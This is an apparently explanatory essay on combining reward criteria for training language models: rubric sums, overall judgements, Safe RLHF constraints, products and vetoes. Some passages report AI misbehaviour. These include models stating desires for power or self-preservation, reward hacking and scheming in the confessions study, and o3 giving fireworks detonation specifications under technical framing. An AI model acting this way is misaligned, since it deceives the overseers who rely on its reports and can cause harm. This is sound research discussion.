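The specific version covered five kinds of behaviour: stating a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication; taking risks; and insisting on an identity of one's own. It had four principles against each, and every comparison used one principle picked at random. In the general version, the grader had to choose whatever was best for humanity. The largest models had 175 billion parameters.

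The general reward model was slightly worse than the specific one at detecting the five behaviours, but it was better at recognising ordinary harmful replies than a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Kundu and colleagues then used the general model for reinforcement learning, together with human judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting policy almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with principles against specific, familiar harms, and it stated a desire for power much less often. This is good evidence for the point about omissions, because the general principle reduced a problem that the specific principles had not prevented.

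The general version was not quite as general as it sounds. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reproduces it, slightly reworded, as nine statements. Two of these, which tell the model to put humanity's good before its own interests and not to threaten humanity, come fairly close to the behaviours on the specific list. The method also needed large models, because the ability to recognise subtler behaviours appeared rather abruptly as models grew.

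The experiment is evidence about how much a developer has to write down. It doesn't compare an overall judgement with a sum of separate scores, because the grader gave one verdict per comparison in both versions. Kundu and colleagues conclude that detailed principles still give finer control over particular harms, and they worry that a short principle leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) develops this worry, arguing that a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favour the perspectives most common there, and developers may find this hard to detect before release.

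### The whole rubric, one score

A developer can also write a detailed list of criteria and still ask the grader for one score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a weighted sum of separate verdicts on the criteria.

The study used about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. A language model read a reference answer to each prompt and wrote a rubric for that prompt alone, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them in one of two ways.

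With explicit aggregation, the grader decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

With implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole rubric with its labels and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, without a formula for weighting the criteria.

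One of the published rubrics shows how the formula can go wrong. A patient has severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The standard calculation gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer gives only about 150 in the first four hours because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights total 5.3.

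Suppose one reply applies the formula correctly, cites the patient's values, notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution, and then recommends the full 780 units. It meets one essential, one important and one optional criterion, so its reward is 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38. A second reply recommends 150 units and explains nothing. It gets 1.0 for the dose and at most 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, so its reward is at most 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36. The reply that recommends five times the safe dose therefore scores higher. A grader given the whole rubric may weigh the dosing error more heavily than the correct steps before it.

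Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation performed best overall, though they don't quantify its lead over explicit aggregation in their discussion. The headline gains, up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, are relative improvements over a grader that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to developers. They tested explicit aggregation with only one hand-picked set of weights, so it might have done better with others.

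Gunjal and colleagues' paper (ICLR 2026) therefore does not support making an overall judgement without a list of criteria. A smaller experiment in the paper shows how much the grader's information mattered. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. In each case the grader gave a single overall score.

| What the grader received besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
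|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, nearly as much as a rubric alone. HealthBench also favours policies trained on rubrics, because it grades with rubrics. This may partly explain why the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which only checks the answer, was so much smaller.

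Two further results support the claims about weights and omissions. When the researchers removed the importance labels from the rubrics, the HealthBench score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels. The difference is probably noise, because what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another, but the stated weights evidently had little effect. The policy did worse when the researchers replaced the individual rubrics with the same four generic criteria for every prompt. The criteria were that replies be correct, complete, concise and useful, which left out what particular prompts required.

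The rubric helped weak graders most. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the trained policy scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without one. With a 14-billion-parameter grader, the difference was 0.1 points, and with GPT-4o-mini it was 2.6.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues give another argument for separate verdicts in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. A weighted sum of the verdicts gives partial credit, so a policy that fails a difficult task can still learn from the criteria it met. However, a single rating from 1 to 10 can also give partial credit. The researchers wrote rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then improved on four reasoning tests that did not come from those documents. The reported improvement is over the model before this training, so it doesn't show that separate verdicts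 work better than a single score.

### Weights that change with the request

The painkiller and the condolence letter defeat fixed weights, but a formula can use different weights for different requests. This is how ArmoRM, the reward model from Wang and colleagues, works. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying reward models, describes its parts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reads the request and the response, and a final layer turns its internal state into 19 scores. A second, much smaller network, called a gating network, receives only the representation of the request and produces 19 weights that add up to one. The reward is, apart from a correction for bias,

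R(x, y) = g₁(x)s₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)s₁₉(x, y)

where x is the request, y is the response, s is a score and g is a weight. For the painkiller question, the gating network could give accuracy a weight of 0.9, and for the letter it could give it 0.5. With those weights, the formula picks the right reply both times.

The method needs little compute once a language model is available. Wang and colleagues fitted the 19 scores with ordinary linear regression on a CPU, then trained the gating network on a single graphics card without changing the language model. They credit the gating network with improving the results on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where they also compare their model with one that has 340 billion parameters.

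ArmoRM doesn't solve the problem of the courteous lie, because its weights depend on the request and not on the response. For any one question, courtesy counts as much in a false reply as in a true one. ArmoRM's list of 19 objectives can also leave things out. Developers lose some of the transparency that made separate scores attractive. They can still read the weights for any given request, but no single set of priorities covers all requests, and *reward-lens* cautions that treating the model as if it had one would be misleading.

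### Writing better criteria

Perhaps the trouble lies in how people and models write lists. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that a badly written rubric can be worse than none, and proposed a way to repair it. They call it recursive rubric decomposition:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes some criteria.
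2. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, it is too coarse to tell them apart, and the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter discards misaligned criteria, meaning those that favour responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over responses from GPT-4o.
4. A second filter discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
5. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

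On average, a rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The reasoning behind these steps comes from an upper bound on the probability that the weighted verdicts prefer the wrong response. In simplified form it is

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−Δ² / 2V)

where Δ is the weighted sum of the criteria's edges and V measures how much their combined verdicts vary because of errors. An edge is how far a criterion tends to point towards the better response. Splitting coarse criteria should raise Δ, as should removing misaligned ones. Removing repeated criteria should lower V, because two copies of a criterion make the same mistakes. The bound assumes that every remaining criterion points the right way on average, which is why the misalignment filter is needed. That filter is crude, though, since the weaker model sometimes writes the better response.

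Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on two sets of response pairs. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The other set, PPE, has 10,200 pairs with human preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the grader chose the right response.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
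|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (overall judgement) | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Decomposed and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Decomposed and filtered, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Decomposed and filtered, weights corrected for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

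The second and third rows are strong evidence for overall judgements. Ordinary rubrics did worse than no rubric in seven of the eight comparisons. With a rubric written from the prompt alone, GPT-4o scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses on JudgeBench. Ties may explain part of this, because two responses that meet the same criteria get equal sums, so the formula ranks neither higher.

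The decomposed rubrics beat the overall judgement everywhere, but the headline gain of 17.7 points for GPT-4o on JudgeBench overstates what decomposition contributed. The rubric writer had seen answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and the grader without a rubric had not. When a question has a correct answer, the grader can get it from the rubric. When all the sample responses came from GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3%, reducing the gain to 6.7 points. Shen and colleagues think that samples from another model help by showing different styles of reasoning, which may also be true.

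The third and fourth rows give a fairer comparison, because both rubric writers saw the same kinds of sample responses and neither method used special weights. For GPT-4o, splitting and filtering added 3.2 points on JudgeBench, which could easily be chance with 350 pairs, and 6.5 points on PPE, which is unlikely to be chance. Better criteria therefore seem to help a grader match human preferences, but a developer has to do a lot of work before a list of criteria beats simply asking which response is better.

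The rubrics also worked as rewards. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 real user prompts, using an open 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI to check responses against the criteria. The reward rose by roughly 150% to 160% for Qwen and 55% to 60% for Llama, compared with 10% to 20% for other rubric methods. These percentages are weak evidence by themselves, because narrower criteria are harder to meet at first and leave more room for improvement. The tests after training are more informative. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant skills, Qwen scored 82.8% and Llama 71.1%, each the highest of any method tried for that model, including one that used an overall AI judgement as the reward. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, Qwen gained 16.0 points for following instructions, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. Both tests use written criteria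 for each prompt, so here too the tests resemble the training.

### Do separate questions agree better with people?

The case for separate scores relies partly on the claim that a grader answers narrow questions more accurately when it gets them one at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are recent models from their makers' cheaper tiers.

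The study used 1,021 texts that people had already rated, including chatbot replies, chemistry answers and essays by learners of English. It drew the texts from seven public benchmarks and arranged them in nine panels, two with yes-or-no criteria and seven with mostly graded scales. This gave 5,003 pairs, each combining one text with one criterion. In one run, the grader received a single criterion per request. In another, it received the whole rubric at once and returned a verdict on every criterion. The grader never reduced these verdicts to one score, so the second run is not implicit aggregation. The comparison isolates the effect of grading each criterion in a separate request.

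Reading the whole rubric hardly affected accuracy. In 27 comparisons (three graders on nine panels), the whole-rubric run was more accurate in 13, less accurate in 11 and equally accurate in 3. Over all panels, it raised accuracy by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek.

Most of that small advantage came from the learners' essays, where Luna gained 5.9 points and Gemini 6.1. These were the only two changes that remained significant under the researchers' main correction for the number of comparisons. Without the essays, Luna and Gemini did slightly better with separate questions, by 0.5 and 0.7 points, and DeepSeek did 1.2 points worse, but none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Even the gains on the essays may not reflect better reading, because all three graders had marked the essays far more severely than the human raters, and Luna and Gemini marked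 a little less severely when given the whole rubric.

Switching the mode changed Luna's verdict on 24.3% of pairs, DeepSeek's on 22.6% and Gemini's on 11.6%. But sending the same whole-rubric request twice also changed between 7% and 14% of verdicts, so a large part of the difference is ordinary inconsistency. The two main runs were eight days apart, so a model update in between could also have contributed. The remaining changes seem to move verdicts towards the human labels about as often as away from them.

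Asking about each criterion separately took 4.9 times as many requests as asking about them together, but cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. Much of the cost comes from the reasoning a grader writes about each criterion, which it has to produce either way.

Neither mode was very accurate on some panels. The worst result was on the panel from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant replies. A constant guess, made without reading the reply, matched 60.0% of the human ratings exactly, which was more than any grader matched in either mode. With separate questions, Gemini matched 54.6%, DeepSeek 46.8% and Luna 39.2%. With the whole rubric, Gemini fell to about 50%, DeepSeek rose to 49.3% and Luna did not change.

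The graders could still be useful for training. A grader that scored every reply one point too low would never match a human rating, but it would rank the replies perfectly. A constant guess can't rank them at all. A better measure is weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A constant guess gets 0. On HelpSteer2, the graders averaged 0.31 with the human labels, so they agree with humans more than chance would, but not by a lot.

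They agreed with one another much better. The table gives average weighted kappa on the seven panels with graded scales. The figures also include Jev, a model that writes no text and answers all the criteria together by assigning probabilities to the permitted answers.

| Panel | Separate questions: with each other | Separate questions: with people | Whole rubric: with each other | Whole rubric: with people |
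|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
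| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

On every panel and in both modes, the graders agreed more with each other than with people. Some of the gap comes from the human labels, because people disagree among themselves. On four of the six panels with several raters, the graders agreed with the labels at least as well as one rater agreed with the others. HelpSteer2's correctness ratings also almost duplicate its helpfulness ratings, so the two don't cleanly measure separate criteria. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top mark.

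But the graders also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the other graders' verdicts on Jev's 84 most confident errors on these panels. With separate questions, 96.0% of those verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. With the whole rubric, 96.8% did. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many.

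A developer who checks one grader against another will therefore overestimate how well it agrees with people, whichever way the questions are asked. Combining the graders doesn't remove the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of the three language models on each pair, and it didn't beat the most accurate single grader on any panel in either mode.

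## The case for limits and separate rewards instead of a sum

Neither a weighted sum nor an overall judgement rules out trade-offs between dimensions. In a sum, enough warmth and detail can make up for a false statement, and a grader that gives one overall score may make the same trade-off without anyone noticing. Some researchers want to forbid certain trade-offs altogether. They would make honesty or safety a minimum standard that responses have to meet, a veto that cancels the rest of the reward, or a separate reward that is never added to the sum.

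*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) objects to what it calls compensation, where a response that misses a critical criterion can win back the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adds that a sum treats a rubric as an unordered checklist, although some criteria depend on others. For example, a response that gets a diagnosis wrong could still earn points for clearly explaining how to treat the wrong disease.

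Giving honesty enough weight that gains elsewhere can never offset a loss of it leaves the policy with little reward for becoming more helpful. Suppose scores run from 1 to 10 and the weights add up to one. The other scores can rise by at most nine points each, so for a one-point loss of honesty to outweigh any such gains, the weight of honesty must be more than nine times the other weights combined. That puts it above 0.9, leaving less than 0.1 for all other dimensions.

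### A bound on average harm

One alternative is to maximise a single dimension and set thresholds for the others. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes these thresholds as minimum performance requirements. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) maximised helpfulness under a limit on harm.

Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. Then they ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%). The researchers used the labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.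 Although these labels came from people, an AI grader could supply both the reward and the cost.

The policy should get the highest average reward R that keeps the average cost C at or below a threshold. To achieve this, training increases

R − λC

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the training procedure adjusts as it goes. While the average cost is above the threshold, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the cost is below the threshold, λ falls. The rule is

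ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − threshold)

where α sets the size of the step. In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues used a threshold of −3, a starting λ of 1 and an α of 0.04. The table works through three updates with these settings and invented average costs.

| Update | λ before | Average cost | Cost minus threshold | Change in ln λ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
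| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 5 | +0.200 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.22 | −1 | 2 | +0.098 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.35 | −5 | −2 | −0.108 | 1.21 |

At the start, one point of reward makes up for one point of cost. After two updates, it takes 1.35 points. By the third update, the policy is safer than the threshold requires, so λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again. The policy is still maximising a weighted sum at any given moment, but the developer chooses the limit and the procedure adjusts the weight to enforce it.

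Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, through three rounds of this training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which by the usual formula means winning about 89% of comparisons. The team also collected new labels in every round and, from the second round on, new prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so these gains don't come from the multiplier alone.

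A more direct test compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still judged the changing multiplier better on both qualities.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to stay within the limit, but they found that too hard to enforce and applied it to the average cost instead. Harmless responses can therefore offset a harmful one. For example, four responses with costs of −6, −6, −6 and 6 average −3, which satisfies the limit even though the last response is clearly harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that nothing formally guarantees that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a limit that holds with high probability.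 *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes.

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that read images as well as text. With the ordinary updates, λ could grow so large that the model collapsed, so they capped λ. During training, λ climbed quickly to the cap and stayed there while the model became safer. λ then rose and fell while the cost was near the threshold, and finally sank to zero.

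They trained three models of about seven billion parameters and had GPT-4o compare each with its original version on five benchmarks. All three became safer and more helpful on every benchmark, but they were far from the safest models in the study. On the team's own benchmark, the constrained version of LLaVA-1.5 won 57.9% of safety comparisons with the original, while a version trained only for safety won 95.7%. A policy that has met its limit gets no reward for becoming safer, so a developer who wants more safety has to tighten the limit.

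Ji and colleagues also found that the results were much less sensitive to the starting value of the multiplier, λ, when it could change. One of the models ended with win rates of about 70% for both qualities from different starting values. When they held λ fixed, the results depended heavily on the chosen value, and extreme values produced gibberish.

### Scores that go too high

A floor deals with scores that are too low, but a score can also be too high. For example, making a curt reply more courteous improves it until it starts to gush. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in rewards with several components in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They use "proxy point" for the score beyond which raising a component further makes the responses worse.

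The researchers trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One component of the reward, a standard measure called METEOR, compared the line's wording with what a person had said next. The other checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. To judge quality independently, the researchers averaged several other measures of wording and variety. When they trained the model on either component alone, this evaluation score rose at first and then fell.

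To find the best pair of values, they then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all these runs and took its highest point, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. These values differed from the ones they had found for each component alone. The two components are correlated, so training on one also changes the other, and the point at which increasing one starts to hurt depends on the other. Targets that allowed for this correlation worked better than targets estimated separately.

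The most successful method gave each component its own multiplier and trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while hitting both targets exactly. If the intent score is below its target, at 0.44 for example, its multiplier rises and the policy gains reward by matching intent more often. If the score stays above the target, at 0.52 for example, the multiplier keeps falling and can become negative, at which point the policy loses reward for going higher. A sum with fixed positive weights can't do this, because it rewards every further gain.

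This method and a variant that only set floors both beat training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used as many preliminary runs to tune the weights as to find the targets (ten each). The exact-target method also remained more stable when they trained for three times as long. Fixed weights that suit a short run may push a score past its proxy point in a longer one. Even fixing the weights at the best multipliers wouldn't necessarily work, because there is no theoretical guarantee that such training settles on the right policy.

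The experiment demonstrates the mechanism on a small, old model. Moskovitz and colleagues deliberately chose an evaluation measure that would rise and then fall, and they did not intend it to represent human preferences. A developer therefore can't use the results to find the proxy point for politeness, or to learn whether honesty has one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the approach to a learned reward model, estimating the proxy point several times and using the most cautious estimate.

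### Products and vetoes

Multipliers act on averages over many responses, but a combination rule can also impose a limit within each response. The best-known recent example is OpenAI's safety training of GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). Earlier OpenAI models had learned to judge from the request whether to comply fully or refuse, which worked badly when the same information could serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, the older model o3 gave full specifications for setting off fireworks material at a distance when the request was phrased as a technical exercise, but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious.

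Safe-completion training grades the response instead. One reward model scores safety from 0 to 1, with 0 for severe or definite violations of the policy and intermediate values for borderline ones. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. A truly unsafe response earns nothing, however helpful it is.

On its own, this formula would also give almost nothing to refusals, because a refusal doesn't do what the user asked. Yuan and colleagues therefore let a response score well on helpfulness if it either does the task or explains the refusal and offers useful alternatives. Suppose a dangerous but complete answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Their products are 0.09, 0.10 and 0.60, so training strongly favors offering alternatives.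 A plain average would give 0.50, 0.55 and 0.80, which keeps the same order but leaves the dangerous answer with more than half the reward it would get with a safety score of 1.

Multiplying the scores still lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety. A very helpful response with a slight violation, scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, earns 0.72 and beats the safe alternatives, which earn 0.60. Multiplication is strict only when the safety score is close to zero.

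To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. The models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Across the two comparisons, the remaining violations were less severe, and the safe responses were more helpful. This is good evidence for grading responses instead of requests. It is weaker evidence for the product rule, because the supervised training before reinforcement learning also changed, and they didn't train a version that summed the scores.

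A veto is stricter. *CARE* (2026) adds constraints against reward hacking to an ordinary rubric and multiplies the rubric reward by their verdicts, each of which is 0 or 1:

r_veto = r × c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

One broken constraint reduces the whole reward to zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, a confirmed pitfall likewise cancels the credit for a correct final answer and for meeting other criteria. A veto of this kind would have changed the result for the acidosis rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, where a reply recommending five times the safe dose beat a reply with the right dose, because the overdose would have scored zero.

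*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a milder option, which is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. A response that fails one criterion loses the credit for that group but keeps the credit it earned for other groups.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier example of the veto, and *CARE* lists it among methods in which vetoes proved effective. Huang and colleagues combine the veto with a saturation rule, which gives less and less credit for further gains on a dimension where the response already scores well. This limits how far one excellent score can make up for poor ones, much as the targets of Moskovitz and colleagues do.

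The table applies four rules to invented replies with scores from 0 to 1. The veto rule gives the average if honesty is at least 0.5 and zero otherwise.

| Reply | Honesty | Helpfulness | Politeness | Average | Minimum | Product | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and false | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | **0.70** | 0.20 | **0.18** | 0 |
| Blunt and correct | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 | **0.60** |
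| Vague but mostly correct | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.53 | **0.40** | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The polite falsehood ranks first by the average. The vague reply ranks first by the minimum, because it has no very low scores, though it has no high ones either. The polite falsehood also ranks first by the product, because a low score for politeness lowers the product as much as an equally low score for honesty. If politeness is left out, the products are 0.18, 0.54 and 0.24, and the blunt reply wins easily. OpenAI's formula has only two factors, and if a developer added politeness as a third, rudeness alone could reduce a reward to zero.

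Only the veto picks the blunt, correct reply from the full set of scores, because it treats honesty differently from the other two dimensions. Saturation would help less here, because capping each score at 0.7 would make all three averages 0.53. Williams found that combination rules performed alike, but replies with scores this uneven were probably rare in that data.

### A separate reward for honesty

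All of these rules produce one reward for one response, so honesty still competes with whatever else the reward includes. OpenAI's confessions method (Joglekar et al., *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, December 2025) avoids this by rewarding honesty on a different piece of text.

The model answers the user as usual and then, when asked, writes a confession, a report on whether the answer followed the letter and the spirit of its instructions. A grader scores this report for honesty alone, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If a model passes a programming test by cheating and then admits it, it keeps the reward for passing and also gets the reward for an honest report. Because the two rewards are separate, the developer doesn't have to decide how to weigh honesty against success.

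The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it for invented facts, ignored instructions, reward hacking and scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). When the model had misbehaved in its answer, it often reported this in the confession. But the training made confessions only modestly more honest, so much of that honesty was present before the training.

The method also leaves the original answer unchanged, so a user who reads a false answer and never sees the confession is no better off, though a developer can use confessions to find and discard bad answers. A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. The incentive also works only if telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the grader. If the grader can't check what the model did, a plausible denial may score as well as an honest confession.

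### Objections

Setting limits requires value judgements, just as setting weights does. With a veto at 0.5, the vague reply in the table keeps its reward of 0.53, and with a veto at 0.65 it gets nothing. Developers have to decide how much honesty is enough, and the numbers seldom have an obvious meaning. Dai and colleagues used a threshold of 0 in their first round, which is the cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe responses, and a stricter threshold of −3 in the next two, which has no such meaning.

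Moskovitz and colleagues offer a partial answer by deriving their targets from data. Moving the targets up or down by 10% made the results worse, so the data did show which settings worked better. But those settings were best only on their evaluation measure, and choosing that measure is also a value judgement.

A threshold can also hide the trade-off a developer is making between helpfulness and harm. A developer who chooses weights decides in advance how much helpfulness should offset a given amount of harm. With a multiplier, that rate is set during training and keeps changing, so the developer learns only afterwards how much helpfulness was lost to the threshold.

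Grading errors are a more practical difficulty, and vetoes magnify them. Suppose the grader gives the vague reply 0.45 for honesty instead of 0.6. Its average falls from 0.53 to 0.48, but under the veto its reward falls from 0.53 to zero. More vetoes mean more chances for such an error. If each of k checks wrongly condemns a good response with probability e, and the errors are independent, the response loses its entire reward with probability

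1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If ten independent checks each have a 2% false alarm rate, a response that should pass them all has about an 18% chance of failing at least one. In an average of ten equally weighted criteria, each false alarm would lower the reward by only a tenth of its maximum.

Vetoes therefore suit questions that graders answer very reliably. With the largest grader that Mu and colleagues tested, a veto on threats would seldom be wrong, while a veto on accuracy would often punish good responses and let bad ones through. What the grader sees also matters. In *V-Rubrics*, the grader sees the response and one written criterion but not the image, so it cannot detect a criterion that describes the image wrongly.

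Constraints on averages are less sensitive to a single error, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but they are still vulnerable to bias. In the last round of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified the safety of about 14% of test responses. If most of its errors on the policy's responses are missed harms, the average cost will look acceptable, λ will fall, and the policy can remain harmful. Ji and colleagues found harm harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 labelled comparisons, their cost model ranked 54.5% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance, compared with 82.2% for their reward model. With 30,000 comparisons, the figures were 80.4% and 86.3%.

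Products and vetoes also give the policy little to learn from when a score is near zero. If safety is 0.05, raising helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.03 to the product but 0.30 to an equally weighted average. This is intentional, since a dangerous answer shouldn't earn much more reward for being more helpful. But the product also gives little reward for improving safety when helpfulness is low. If helpfulness is 0.1, raising safety from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only 0.04.

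Multiplying the scores works worst when every response to a prompt is unsafe. If the policy generates four responses and all score zero for safety, their products are all zero, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the four differed on other dimensions, a sum would still favour the one that scored best on those, and a finer safety scale might show that one was less dangerous than the rest.

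OpenAI's design reduces this risk in two ways. First, borderline violations get partial safety scores, so a somewhat safer response can get a higher reward. Second, before reinforcement learning begins, the policy is trained on examples of direct answers, restricted answers and refusals with alternatives, so most groups of responses should contain at least one safe enough to get a reward.

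## Whether the scores move together more than they should

Weights, thresholds and vetoes all depend on the honesty score mostly measuring honesty. In the Great Wall example, suppose the replies' manner affected the grader's honesty scores, raising the polite reply's from 3 to 6 and lowering the blunt reply's from 9 to 7. With the weights that strongly favour honesty (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), the polite but false reply would then win by 6.9 to 6.3. It would also pass a veto that requires at least 5 for honesty.

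The halo effect makes scores on different dimensions rise and fall together, but so does real quality. A capable model tends to write replies that are accurate, complete and clear, and a grader is right to give those replies high marks on all three. Williams found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on different principles correlated, which could be because of either the replies or the grader.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early studies mostly validated AI graders by correlating their scores with human ones. A grader can do well on this test without discriminant validity, which is the degree to which scores meant to measure different things actually do so. Suppose that human scores for fluency and for relevance each correlate at 0.7 with general quality. A grader that returned general quality under both names would then correlate at 0.7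 with the human scores on each dimension, so it would appear to measure both.

Scores are more likely to move together more than they should when the dimensions are loosely defined. SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, defines fluency as the quality of individual sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later projects in which AI graders scored fluency on SummEval. One used SummEval's definition, one used its own, and one gave none. Without a definition, a grader may have to rely mostly on its general impression.

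### The arithmetic of a shared impression

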